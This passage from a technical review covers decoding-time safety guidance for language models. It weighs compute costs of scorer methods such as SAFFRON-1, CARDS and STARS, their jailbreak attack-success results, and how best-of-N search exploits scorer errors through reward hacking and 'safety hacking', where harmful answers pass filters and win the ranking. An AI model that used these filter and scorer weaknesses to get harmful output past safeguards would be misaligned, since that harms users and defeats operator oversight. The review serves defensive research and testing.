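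| Method | Base-model tokens per token read | Scorer tokens per token read | Cost with a 1B scorer | Cost with an 8B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokenwise, one pass | 1 | 1 | 1.125 | 2 |
| Tokenwise, 10 candidates | 1 | 10 | 2.25 | 11 |
| Blockwise, K = 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 32 |

These figures assume that the scorer, like most language models, keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that each step processes only the new one. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) points out that some scorers use bidirectional networks, which have to reprocess the whole prefix at every step. In a 200-token answer, the average prefix is about 100 tokens long, so scoring ten candidates this way would add 125 times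 the base model's work instead of 1.25 times.

### Memory, waiting and clock time

At 16 bits per weight, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB and the scorer 2 GB. Each also needs its own cache. Llama 3 8B stores about 130 kilobytes per token and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 about 33, so 64 conversations of 1,000 tokens need 8.4 GB for the base model and 2.1 GB for the scorer. In total, the scorer adds about 17% to the base model's memory use, and a reward model as large as the base model would double it. Memory limits how many users one card can serve at a time, so a large scorer reduces capacity even when it adds little computation.

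The wait for the first word depends on how much text is generated before a candidate is chosen. Einbinder and colleagues measured about 70 tokens per second on Mistral-7B under light guidance. At that speed, a 32-token block takes just under half a second to generate and a 256-token answer takes 3.7 seconds, even if all the candidates run in parallel, and scoring adds to both times. With tokenwise guidance, the user waits only for both models to process the prompt and take one step each.

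Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. To produce one token for one user, the graphics card has to read every weight from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The scorer can evaluate ten candidates with one read of its weights, so on a lightly loaded card, scoring ten may take little longer than scoring one. A busy server already handles many users in each batch, so operation counts predict its running time better. Research code also adds delays that neither operation counts nor memory reads account for.

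### One pass for the whole vocabulary

An ordinary scorer reads the prefix with one candidate attached and outputs one number, while a one-pass scorer reads only the prefix and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. GeDi already worked this way, but DExperts needed two passes, one for each of its small models. Rashid and colleagues trained a one-pass scorer on their best-continuation target and timed it against other methods on A40 and A100 GPUs. The scorer was as large as the base model except where the table notes otherwise.

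| Method | 100 summaries: minutes | average reward | 50 dialogue answers: minutes | average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 |
| ARGS | 32 | 1.46 | 26 | 1.41 |
| Controlled Decoding | 29 | 1.15 | 27 | 1.24 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 17 | 1.73 | 20 | 1.92 |
| One-pass scorer | 5 | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 |
| One-pass scorer, half size | – | – | 3 | 1.41 |
| DPO (fine-tuned) | 2 | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 |

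The measured times match the operation counts fairly well. With ten candidates and a scorer the size of the base model, ARGS should require 11 times as much work as unguided decoding, and it took 13 to 16 times as long. The one-pass scorer should double the work, and decoding with it took 2.5 times as long. These base models had only 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, but results were similar in a test with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, which took 5 minutes unguided, 11 with the one-pass scorer and 48 with ARGS.

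The one-pass scorer also got higher rewards than ARGS, but it had a different training target too, so this doesn't show that scoring in one pass improves accuracy. With standard errors of 0.12 to 0.19, several of the differences in dialogue could be due to chance.

Troshin and colleagues separate the two effects. Imagine a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every possible next token. An ordinary scorer runs its whole network for each cell, so it can fit almost any table. A one-pass scorer condenses the prefix into a vector h of d numbers and computes

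$$\text{score}(v) = h \cdot w + h \cdot W e(v)$$

where e(v) is a vector that represents the token v, and w and W contain learned weights. The first term rates the prefix, and the second estimates how much the next token changes that rating. Every row of the table is then a mixture of the same d patterns, or in mathematical terms, the table has a rank of at most d.

The paper's example of a rule that exceeds this limit is a list of forbidden pairs of first names and surnames. If each first name has a different set of forbidden surnames, and there are more than d such sets, the scorer can't reproduce the whole list, however well it processes the prefix.

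Troshin and colleagues found that the toxicity scores from Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding scorer formed a table with a rank below d, even though the scorer reads each candidate separately. They trained a one-pass student to copy it and tested both on 10,000 prompts. The student matched its teacher's trade-off between toxicity and fluency with GPT-2 Large and with Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Guidance from a one-pass scorer trained directly on the labels gave slightly less fluent text at low levels of toxicity. Troshin and colleagues also note that separate readings were more accurate in work on value augmented sampling, and continuations of 20 tokens are an easy case. A safety policy with many exceptions might need a table of higher rank than toxicity does, and a developer can check by comparing a one-pass student with its teacher on that policy.

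A second weakness is that the training data contain only one or a few next tokens after each prefix, so most of the scorer's outputs get no direct training. Troshin and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the scores of randomly chosen tokens towards the score of the prefix, so that guidance leaves tokens not seen after that prefix in training roughly as likely as before.

### SAFFRON-1

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed safety test of a one-pass scorer. Its scorer is called a multifurcation reward model because it scores every branch from a prefix at once. The base model was Llama 3 8B, and the original scorer was Llama Guard 3 1B.

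To make training labels, they ran Llama Guard on successive prefixes of the conversations in HH-RLHF and stored 4 million scores, one per token. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict each stored score from the prefix without its last token. Each example trains only the output for the token that came next. The copy therefore learns to predict Llama Guard's score for the text so far, not the value function.

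Decoding is a form of beam search:

1. The procedure keeps N prefixes, where N is the search width.
2. The base model lists the likeliest next tokens for each prefix, up to a total probability of 0.8.
3. The scorer reads each prefix once and rates all of these tokens.
4. The procedure keeps the N best extended prefixes and repeats.

Qiu and colleagues tested it against a strong jailbreak attack on two sets of harmful requests. They capped answers at 32 tokens and gave every defence the same average number of operations as best-of-32. By the count above, that is about 36 times as many as plain decoding uses. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

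| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-N | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

SAFFRON-1 needed roughly 60 TFLOP (trillion floating-point operations) per prompt to bring attack success on Harmful HEx-PHI down to about 0.4, while the best older method needed about 190. Widening the search lowers attack success steadily but takes much more compute. The success rate was 0.827 at a width of 1, 0.667 at 4, 0.497 at 16 and still 0.336 at 64.

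The older tree searches probably did worse than best-of-N because they call the scorer so often. To choose among K next steps, an ordinary scorer has to run K times, whereas best-of-N runs it once on each finished answer. When Qiu and colleagues let beam search explore four continuations of each prefix instead of two, attack success fell from 0.781 to 0.562, but compute rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Looking two steps further ahead in Monte Carlo tree search raised compute from 81 to 87 TFLOP and lowered attack success only from 0.906 to 0.875. Qiu and colleagues add that search on reasoning problems can use majority voting among final answers, which doesn't work for open-ended requests. The number of scorer calls is a more likely explanation than unreliable scores for short prefixes, because SAFFRON-1 learned from the same guard model's prefix scores and beat best-of-N.

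The claim that wider search is always less efficient is weaker than it looks. Qiu and colleagues define efficiency as

$$\frac{\log(\text{compute limit}/\text{compute used})}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

and the limit is a number they choose. With their limit of 500 TFLOP, the efficiency of beam search falls from 1.80 to 0.80 as it widens. With a limit of 5,000 it would rise from 4.75 to 4.89. Comparing methods at the same cost avoids this problem. At about 90 TFLOP, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search. These scaling experiments, including the comparison of 60 with 190 TFLOP, used only a tenth of the Harmful HEx-PHI prompts. The reported rates fit a sample of 32, where a single prompt moves the result by 3 percentage points. The main table is firmer, because it covers the full set and agrees with the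 200 prompts of Ai2 Refusals.

On a scale from −10 to +10, most of the one-pass version's scores were within 1 point of Llama Guard's. Its scores are arbitrary for tokens that never appear in the training text, and Qiu and colleagues prove that training never adjusts part of the output layer for these tokens. They therefore forbid them. Many of these tokens are non-English, so a system guided this way could have trouble answering in other languages. Troshin and colleagues' penalty seems the gentler solution for a product with international users. The one-pass scorer also works only with base models that share its tokenizer.

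Thirty-two tokens is about two sentences, so the tests don't show whether an answer that starts safely stays safe. They also include no harmless requests, so the rate of needless refusals is unknown. In printed examples, SAFFRON-1's refusals were more varied than those of DeepAlign, a fine-tuned defence that began 77% of its answers with the same phrase. All the cost figures are operation counts. Qiu and colleagues ran the experiments on A100 and H100 GPUs but don't report running times, so a developer can't tell from their results how long a user would wait.

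### Heads on hidden states

A developer with access to the base model's internals can score candidates with a small head instead of running a second language model. One score from Einbinder and colleagues' head takes roughly 68 million operations, half a percent of what Mistral-7B needs for a token. However, the base model must process each candidate before the head can read its hidden state, so scoring ten candidates would require running the base model on ten tokens.

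Their filter mostly avoids this because it draws extra candidates only after a rejection. If the first token passes, the base model would have had to process it anyway for the next step, so the check is nearly free. The speed therefore depends on how often the filter intervenes, which the target rate of false interventions, α, controls. These are measured tokens per second on HH-RLHF prompts:

| α | Up to 10 candidates | Up to 40 candidates | Up to 80 candidates |
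|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| 0.25 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| 0.45 | 62.9 | 61.7 | 56.5 |
| 0.85 | 48.8 | 44.7 | 40.0 |

At α = 0.25, where the safety benefit on these prompts became clear, the filter ran only 5% slower than at its lightest setting. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025) describes a similarly light method, in which a small model takes the last hidden state as input and tests candidates one at a time until it accepts one. If it accepts nine candidates in ten, it needs about 1.1 tests per token on average.

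Einbinder and colleagues also provide a rare test on current serving software. They implemented the filter in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models to many users. This version was faster than their research code, ran at similar speeds for α = 0.05 and α = 0.85, and slowed down as the number of candidates grew. This suggests that it draws all its candidates at every step, whether or not the first one passes. If so, the extra candidates slow down responses to harmless questions too, which is a reason to keep the number of candidates low. Ten would probably be enough, since harmlessness barely changed between 10 and 80 candidates.

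The saving reduces flexibility. A head can use only the information in the base model's hidden states, and outside developers who see only text or token probabilities cannot use it.

### Scoring by segment

Tokenwise methods call the scorer at every token, and best-of-N discards whole answers. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* aims between the two with a method known as CARDS. The base model writes until it becomes uncertain about the next token, which often happens where one idea ends and another begins, or until the segment reaches a cap such as 32 tokens. An ordinary reward model then scores the answer so far. CARDS accepts the segment with probability

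$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}\right)$$

where r is the reward, τ is a threshold and β sets the tolerance. With β = 0.5, a segment that scores 0.5 below the threshold has a 37% chance of acceptance. After a rejection, the base model writes a new segment from the same point. The threshold begins slightly above the score of the prompt and rises steadily towards a target.

The CARDS paper reports about 70% less decoding time than earlier methods. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, the saving over ARGS was smaller, at 47% on summaries and 23% in dialogue. For an average summary, they counted 60 base model calls and 597 reward model calls for ARGS, compared with 305 and 33 for CARDS. CARDS therefore needs less computation when the two models are the same size. With an 8-billion-parameter base model and a 1-billion-parameter reward model, the same counts would make CARDS use more than twice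 as many operations as ARGS, because most of its calls are to the larger model.

The target also affects both reward and run time. When Rashid and colleagues raised it from 1.73 to 4.25 in dialogue, the average reward rose from 1.92 to 2.81 and the time from 20 to 50 minutes. At 8.5, the run took 110 minutes and the reward fell to 2.41. High rewards didn't guarantee sensible text. Asked for a guide to being morally good, CARDS produced a question and then a passage about an HIV protein. Ten guided answers to the same dialogue prompt were also nearly identical, with an overlap score of 0.86, compared with 0.29 without guidance.

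Scores for segments are less reliable in long answers. *TreeBoN* found that, in answers longer than 128 tokens, the score a third of the way through correlated little with the final score, even when the segment ended at a natural break.

Segments of varying length cause another problem on a shared server. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) describes a batch of 64 requests in which the reward model can't start until the slowest request finishes its segment. STARS instead checks every request after a fixed number of tokens, such as 15 or 30, so they all stop together. It also catches a segment that is wrong but confidently written, which CARDS might let run on for longer. Quamar and colleagues timed STARS and CARDS on one A6000 card, using 7-billion-parameter models as the language model and the reward model.

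| Method | Tokens per second, whole batch | Tokens discarded per rejection | Win rate against unguided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 210 | – | 50.0% |
| CARDS | 120.5 | 45.2 | 51.5% |
| STARS, 15 tokens | 185 | 15 | 51.2% |
| STARS, 30 tokens | 195 | 30 | 50.8% |

STARS was only 7% to 12% slower than unguided decoding, although its reward model is as large as the base model. A reward model can process 15 finished tokens in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. But the win rates in this test are barely above 50%, so the settings that produced these speeds may have guided decoding very little. The small slowdown also suggests this. With 15-token segments, it leaves time for only about one rejected segment for every seven accepted, even if the reward model took no time.

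A separate comparison on 300 prompts better shows the drawback of fixed segments. STARS, which uses them, won or tied against unguided answers 60.2% of the time with a Llama model and 64.5% with Mistral-7B, while CARDS reached 64.5% and 69.8%. The gap of 4 to 5 points isn't large for 300 prompts, but CARDS did better with both models.

The speed advantage over CARDS is also uncertain. CARDS discarded an average of 45 tokens per rejection, which shouldn't be possible with a cap of 32, so Quamar and colleagues probably ran it without the cap and made the waiting problem worse. They also used Hugging Face Transformers, a general research library, which produced about 3 tokens per second for each request. Software designed for serving large batches would be much faster. The ranking may hold with such software, but the percentages could easily change.

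### Shared caches

Best-of-N, blockwise guidance and tree search create many texts with the same beginning. If each text has its own cache, the GPU stores the prompt once per text. A trie, or prefix tree, stores each shared sequence of tokens once and branches only where the texts diverge. For 32 candidates of 32 tokens each after a 200-token prompt, separate caches hold 32 × 232 = 7,424 entries, while a trie holds 200 + 32 × 32 = 1,224. Tree search saves more because its candidates also share parts of the answer.

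Sharing caches doesn't reduce accuracy, since the models compute the same numbers without repeating the work. Qiu and colleagues built a trie into SAFFRON-1 and gave best-of-N the same benefit in their scaling comparison, so the cache doesn't explain SAFFRON-1's lead. The saving shrinks as answers get longer and diverge. With 1,000-token answers, the same 32 candidates would need 32,200 cache entries instead of 38,400.

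### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model with the help of a smaller one. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely the token is under the two models, and after the first rejection it draws a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual gain at two to three times the speed, with exactly the same output distribution. If the large model accepts each token with probability a and the draft has k tokens, one pass yields on average

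$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens. For a = 0.8 and k = 5, that is 3.7.

Best-of-N and blockwise guidance can use this method unchanged, because the base model generates their candidates unguided. Tokenwise guidance is harder to combine with it, because the check has to use the guided probabilities. A one-pass scorer can supply those probabilities for the whole draft by reading it once. An ordinary scorer with ten candidates per token would have to score 50 separate continuations for a five-token draft.

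Guidance also makes the draft model's words less likely to be accepted. In the wasp example, the exponential rule with λ = 2 cut the probability of "burn" from 0.60 to 0.26. A draft model that imitated the base model perfectly would then have its word accepted only 66% of the time. The loss is small if guidance changes few tokens, which is another practical reason to use a filter that usually leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged.

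Some newer methods trade exactness for speed. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) describes some recent variants that let a reward model check the draft in place of the large model. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) have a small model propose text and a reward model choose among the proposals, which provably approximates the whole-answer optimum for the large model. On mathematics and other reasoning problems, they report up to 28% less total waiting time and, in some settings, higher accuracy than a form of best-of-N that uses the large model. For safety, the small model's own behaviour would matter too, because it writes part of what the user reads.

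## How a scorer is fooled and how that shows

A developer with more computing power can draw more candidates in best-of-N or try more continuations of each block. This improves the answers up to a point, after which the scores keep rising but the answers get worse. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the scorer badly overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated candidate. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item.

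Suppose a safety scorer ranks answers well except at the very top. Of the lowest-scoring 90% of the base model's answers, 70% are safe, and of the next 9%, 95% are safe. But the top 1% includes many harmful answers that the scorer overrates, and only half of it is safe. Best-of-N then gives these results:

| N | Chance that the returned answer is from the top 1% | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
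| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 4 | 4% | 77% |
| 16 | 15% | 84% |
| 64 | 47% | 74% |
| 256 | 92% | 53% |

At N = 256, guidance does more harm than good. A test on 100 random answers would probably miss the fault, since only about one would come from the top 1%.

### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this effect. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, used these to select answers, and checked the selected answers against the gold model. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

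$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where α sets the initial gain and β the rate at which over-optimisation eats into it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline can be slow. If the peak is at N = 16, the formula puts the gain back at zero at about N = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000.

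Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score and reduced the decline after it. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger base model gained less from guidance, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

For quality to fall as the score rises, some errors must be unusually large or concentrated among high-scoring answers, as in the table above. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, selecting for high scores also selects for error, but quality still rises with the score. With equal variances, half of any rise in the score is, on average, a rise in quality.

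They found no neat rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain from any selection method is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise this limit.

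To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gain across data sizes. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises that square root by only 40%. Plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest scorer, so the exact curve is uncertain, but under either curve the highest gain grows slowly with more data. The comparisons came from a model, and human preferences may behave differently.

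### Finding the best N

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true quality of best-of-N answers has at most one turning point as N grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem restricts only the shape of the curve. It doesn't show that quality will decline at any N a developer would use, although they describe reward hacking as inevitable.

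A single turning point is easy to find. The developer draws a large pool of answers, has a trusted judge rate them, and converts the scorer's scores to percentiles. If q(u) is the judge's average rating at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1, the expected quality of best-of-N is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The table at the start of this section uses the same calculation with three bands of percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the N at which the slope of this curve is zero. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws one of the candidates at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · score) instead of always choosing the one with the highest score.

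They tested this on answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using scorers with 44 million parameters and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When quality rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. Some scorers' ratings conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and the best setting for those scorers was no guidance. In a separate simulation, Khalaf and colleagues made the scorer wrong about only the top 5% of answers. When N was about 50 or higher, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

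These experiments measured general quality, not safety. The method also needs a judge that is reliable on the highest-scoring answers, which is hard to achieve because those answers are often the strangest.

### Pessimistic selection

A scorer's average error is a poor guide to how much search it can withstand. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that the gap in quality between the answer best-of-N picks and a good answer has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The other can grow in proportion to √N · ε, where ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers.

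For example, a scorer with a low ε of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be exactly right about 99.75% of answers and completely wrong about the other 0.25%. Among 400 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is an answer the scorer gets wrong, and best-of-N will choose it if the scorer rates it at 1 and everything else lower.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of selection. Each answer gets the weight

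$$w = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where r is its score, β sets the caution, and λ is whatever number makes the average weight 1. For four candidates with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, β = 1 gives selection probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β = 4 they are 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%. Best-of-N would choose the last candidate every time. The guarantee on quality doesn't weaken as N grows, so the developer can set N by budget and tune only β.

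The measured benefit of pessimistic selection depends on the scorer. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, N = 8,192 and a weak 1.4-billion-parameter scorer, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than the unguided model on school mathematics problems, in relative terms, while pessimistic selection was 0.9% more accurate. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, best-of-N gained 13.1% and pessimistic selection 12.4%. Across three sets of mathematics and knowledge questions and four scorers, pessimistic selection did better in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues reported results at the best β for each comparison, which favours their method.

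### Safety hacking

Many systems use two models to choose an answer. A safety filter discards candidates that look harmful, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the two models' mistakes can combine, because the filter lets a few harmful answers through and the reward model may then rank them first. The paper defines safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe.

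Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are harmful, pass the filter, and score higher than every safe answer. The system returns one of these whenever at least one appears among the N candidates, with probability

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

That is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. If a few safe answers also score very highly, the risk is lower. Let t be a reward that 1% of answers exceed while being harmful and accepted, and 0.1% exceed while being safe and accepted. Wachi and colleagues' general bound then gives at least

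$$0.999^{100} - 0.989^{100} \approx 57\%$$

for N = 100. A better filter only delays the problem if the harmful answers it misses still score highest. With one such answer in 10,000, the risk reaches 63% at N = 10,000.

In one simulation, one in 40 accepted answers was harmful, and the reward model's errors were five times as spread out for harmful answers as for safe ones. As the number of candidates, N, increased from 1 to 8,192, the share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. When the errors were equally spread out for both kinds of answer, that share fell to zero by N = 32. More candidates are therefore dangerous only if harmful answers are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards.

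### The experiment with two reward models

The effect was much smaller in real models. Wachi and colleagues collected 893 harmful prompts from three public collections, set aside 179 for calibration and tested on the other 714. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the answers, accepting those it gave at least a 0.95 probability of being safe, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench project classified which answers were harmful. Wachi and colleagues ranked the accepted answers first with Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model from PKU-Alignment, and then with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

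| | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Only harmful answers passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A harmful answer outscored the safe ones | – | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The percentages exclude cases where no candidate passed, and the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. With 256 candidates, at least one safe answer almost always passed the filter. Beaver still ranked a harmful one first often enough to raise the overall rate by nearly half, while Skywork lowered it by a quarter.

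The candidates, the filter's decisions and the judge's labels were identical in both runs, so the filter's accuracy can't explain why the results went in opposite directions. Knowing that this filter lets through harmful answers 9.1% of the time isn't enough to predict whether more search will help. A reward model's average accuracy isn't enough either, because the outcome depends on which answers it scores highest. Harmful answers were overrepresented among Beaver's highest-scoring answers, and safe answers were overrepresented among Skywork's.

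Beaver may not have been wrong by the standard it was trained on. It comes from the Safe RLHF project, which trains its reward model on helpfulness and leaves harm to a separate cost model. A detailed answer to a harmful request can be helpful in that sense, so anyone who ranks with a helpfulness model relies entirely on the filter for safety. Chittepu and colleagues subtract a calibrated penalty for harm from the reward, so that the degree of harm also affects the ranking, but the search can then favour answers whose harm the cost model underestimates.

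The rise also appeared with a different filter, ShieldGemma 2B, but was smaller, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The types of failure changed more clearly. Cases where only harmful answers passed fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while cases where a harmful answer beat a safe one rose to 13.8%.

### A remedy for safety hacking, and where it did worse

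Wachi and colleagues apply pessimistic selection to the answers that pass the filter, after cutting off extreme rewards at fixed limits. They call this constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes. If κ is the average share of harmful answers among those that pass, and s is the distance between the upper and lower reward limits, the chance of returning a harmful answer is at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

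whatever the value of N. The method can't tell which of the accepted answers are harmful. It only limits how far the ranking can concentrate on them.

The bound is loose. In the simulation, with κ = 2.5%, s = 4 and β = 1, the bound was 34%, but the measured rate never exceeded 2.4%. Keeping β large enough still matters in practice. At N = 8,192, reducing it from 1 to 0.02 raised the rate from 1.5% to 15%.

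On the real prompts, the rate of harmful answers with cPes stayed closer than with best-of-N to the rate for a random choice among accepted answers. This helped with Beaver, whose ranking increased the rate of harmful answers, but hurt with Skywork, whose top-ranked answers were safer than average. Because cPes often passed over those answers, it returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. A developer should therefore check whether the reward model favors safer or more harmful answers before choosing cPes, and may do better to replace a bad reward model than to limit its influence.

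The theory also requires the candidates to be independent, complete answers, so it doesn't cover blockwise guidance or tree search. These methods use the scorer repeatedly and may amplify its mistakes more, but Wachi and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Plotting harm against N

An operator can check for both over-optimisation and safety hacking with one plot:

1. Have the base model write, say, 256 answers to each of several hundred prompts, and store the filter's and reward model's scores.
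2. Shuffle each set of answers and record which one the system would return from the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Repeat with new shuffles to reduce noise. (Wachi and colleagues used 100.)
3. Have an independent judge label the selected answers, and plot the share that are harmful against N.
4. Add a second line for a random choice among the accepted answers.

If harm rises above the random line, the ranking is amplifying the filter's mistakes, and the operator should lower N, use pessimistic selection or change the reward model. If the two lines stay together but are both high, the filter is the problem. The operator should also plot how often no candidate passes. With ShieldGemma, that share fell from 14.2% at N = 1 to 1.3% at N = 256, so more of the harmful prompts got some kind of answer at the larger N.

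The judge must be a separate model from the filter and the reward model, and ideally neither of those should have been trained on the judge's labels. Einbinder and colleagues told their safety judge to ignore the user's question and assess only the answer, and to count usable criminal tactics as unsafe even in a text about crime prevention. Without the second rule, an answer could pass just because it included an educational disclaimer. People should check some of the labels, especially for answers with very high scores.

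The test needs a fair number of prompts to detect a rise like Beaver's. At a measured harm rate of around 10%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with 714 prompts but 3 points with 100, so the smaller test could easily miss the rise. A first check that takes less work is to label 100 answers from the top 1% of scores and 100 from the whole range. In the example at the start of this section, about 50 of the first group and 72 of the second would be safe, a clear warning that the scorer is being fooled.

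### Unfamiliar tokens and styles

A scorer can also be wrong because its training data included nothing like the text it is scoring. The clearest case is a one-pass scorer such as SAFFRON-1's, which gets no direct training on most of its outputs. Qiu and colleagues did not label the other likely next tokens as well, because doing so would have required running the original guard model once for each of them.

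Banning tokens that never appear in the training text doesn't help when a common word appears in an unusual place. "Mix" may appear thousands of times in recipes but never after a sentence about cleaning products, so the scorer has to generalise from the recipes. An operator can check for errors like this by taking the tokens that guidance promoted most, adding them to the same prefixes, running the original, slower scorer on the results, and comparing the scores. Large disagreements on these tokens are more worrying than the average disagreement because users will see them.

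There is much less evidence about unfamiliar styles. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) gives one example, from a guard model that labels users' requests and explains its labels. A user asked for places that sell alcohol without checking ID, and the model labeled the request harmless but then explained at length why it was harmful. A keyword-based reward gave this output credit because it checked only for the expected label. A language-model judge that compared the label with the explanation rejected it. A learned scorer is less crude than a keyword match, but it could still learn to treat a polite opening or a safety disclaimer as a sign of a safe answer.

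An operator can test whether wording or format alone changes the score by taking answers with known labels and translating them, turning them into bulleted lists, putting them in slang, or adding a disclaimer, without changing their content. If a disclaimer raises the score of a harmful answer, guidance will tend to produce harmful answers with disclaimers. Answers with a very high score but a very low probability under the base model are also worth reading, because a wide search can find them even though they hardly affect the scorer's average error.

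### Safe openings with harmful endings

Most harmful answers begin harmlessly, but safety datasets usually label whole answers, so a harmless first sentence gets the label "unsafe" if the answer turns harmful later. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in training a system that monitors answers as a model writes them. SingProbe's training rule reduces the effect by giving more weight to the tokens that already look most dangerous, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer has little influence on training.

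This is sensible for a monitor, which should flag nothing until something harmful appears, but less suitable for guidance, which needs a forecast. In the earlier example about bleach and ammonia, "You could" contains nothing harmful, but the base model continues to an unsafe ending 40% of the time. A monitor should rate that prefix as safe, while a prefix scorer should give it a value of 0.60. The monitor's score therefore doesn't help a developer choose between "could" and "mustn't". It signals a problem only once the dangerous word appears, and by then every likely continuation may be bad. SAFFRON-1 has the same weakness, because its scorer predicts a guard model's rating of the text so far.

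The remedy in training is to estimate each prefix's value from several trial continuations. Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers did this, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, but SingProbe's developers avoided it because of the compute it requires.

The same method is practical as an occasional test. An operator can take 500 openings of different lengths that the scorer rates as safe, have the complete guided system finish each one eight times, and give the 4,000 endings to the independent judge. Eight endings are too few to assess a single opening, since even if 20% of its endings are harmful, all eight will be safe 17% of the time. Grouping openings by score solves this. If openings with a predicted 95% chance of ending safely do so only 80% of the time, the scorer is overconfident, and comparing results by length shows where. A scorer that fails only on short openings may still work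 with longer blocks. If it also fails at 100 tokens, it needs retraining, and in the meantime the operator should have a separate filter check each full answer before releasing it.

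## Moving a scorer to another model

Whether a developer can keep a scorer after replacing the base model depends on the scorer's inputs, its outputs and what its scores mean, all of which can change with the new model.

### What changes with the base model

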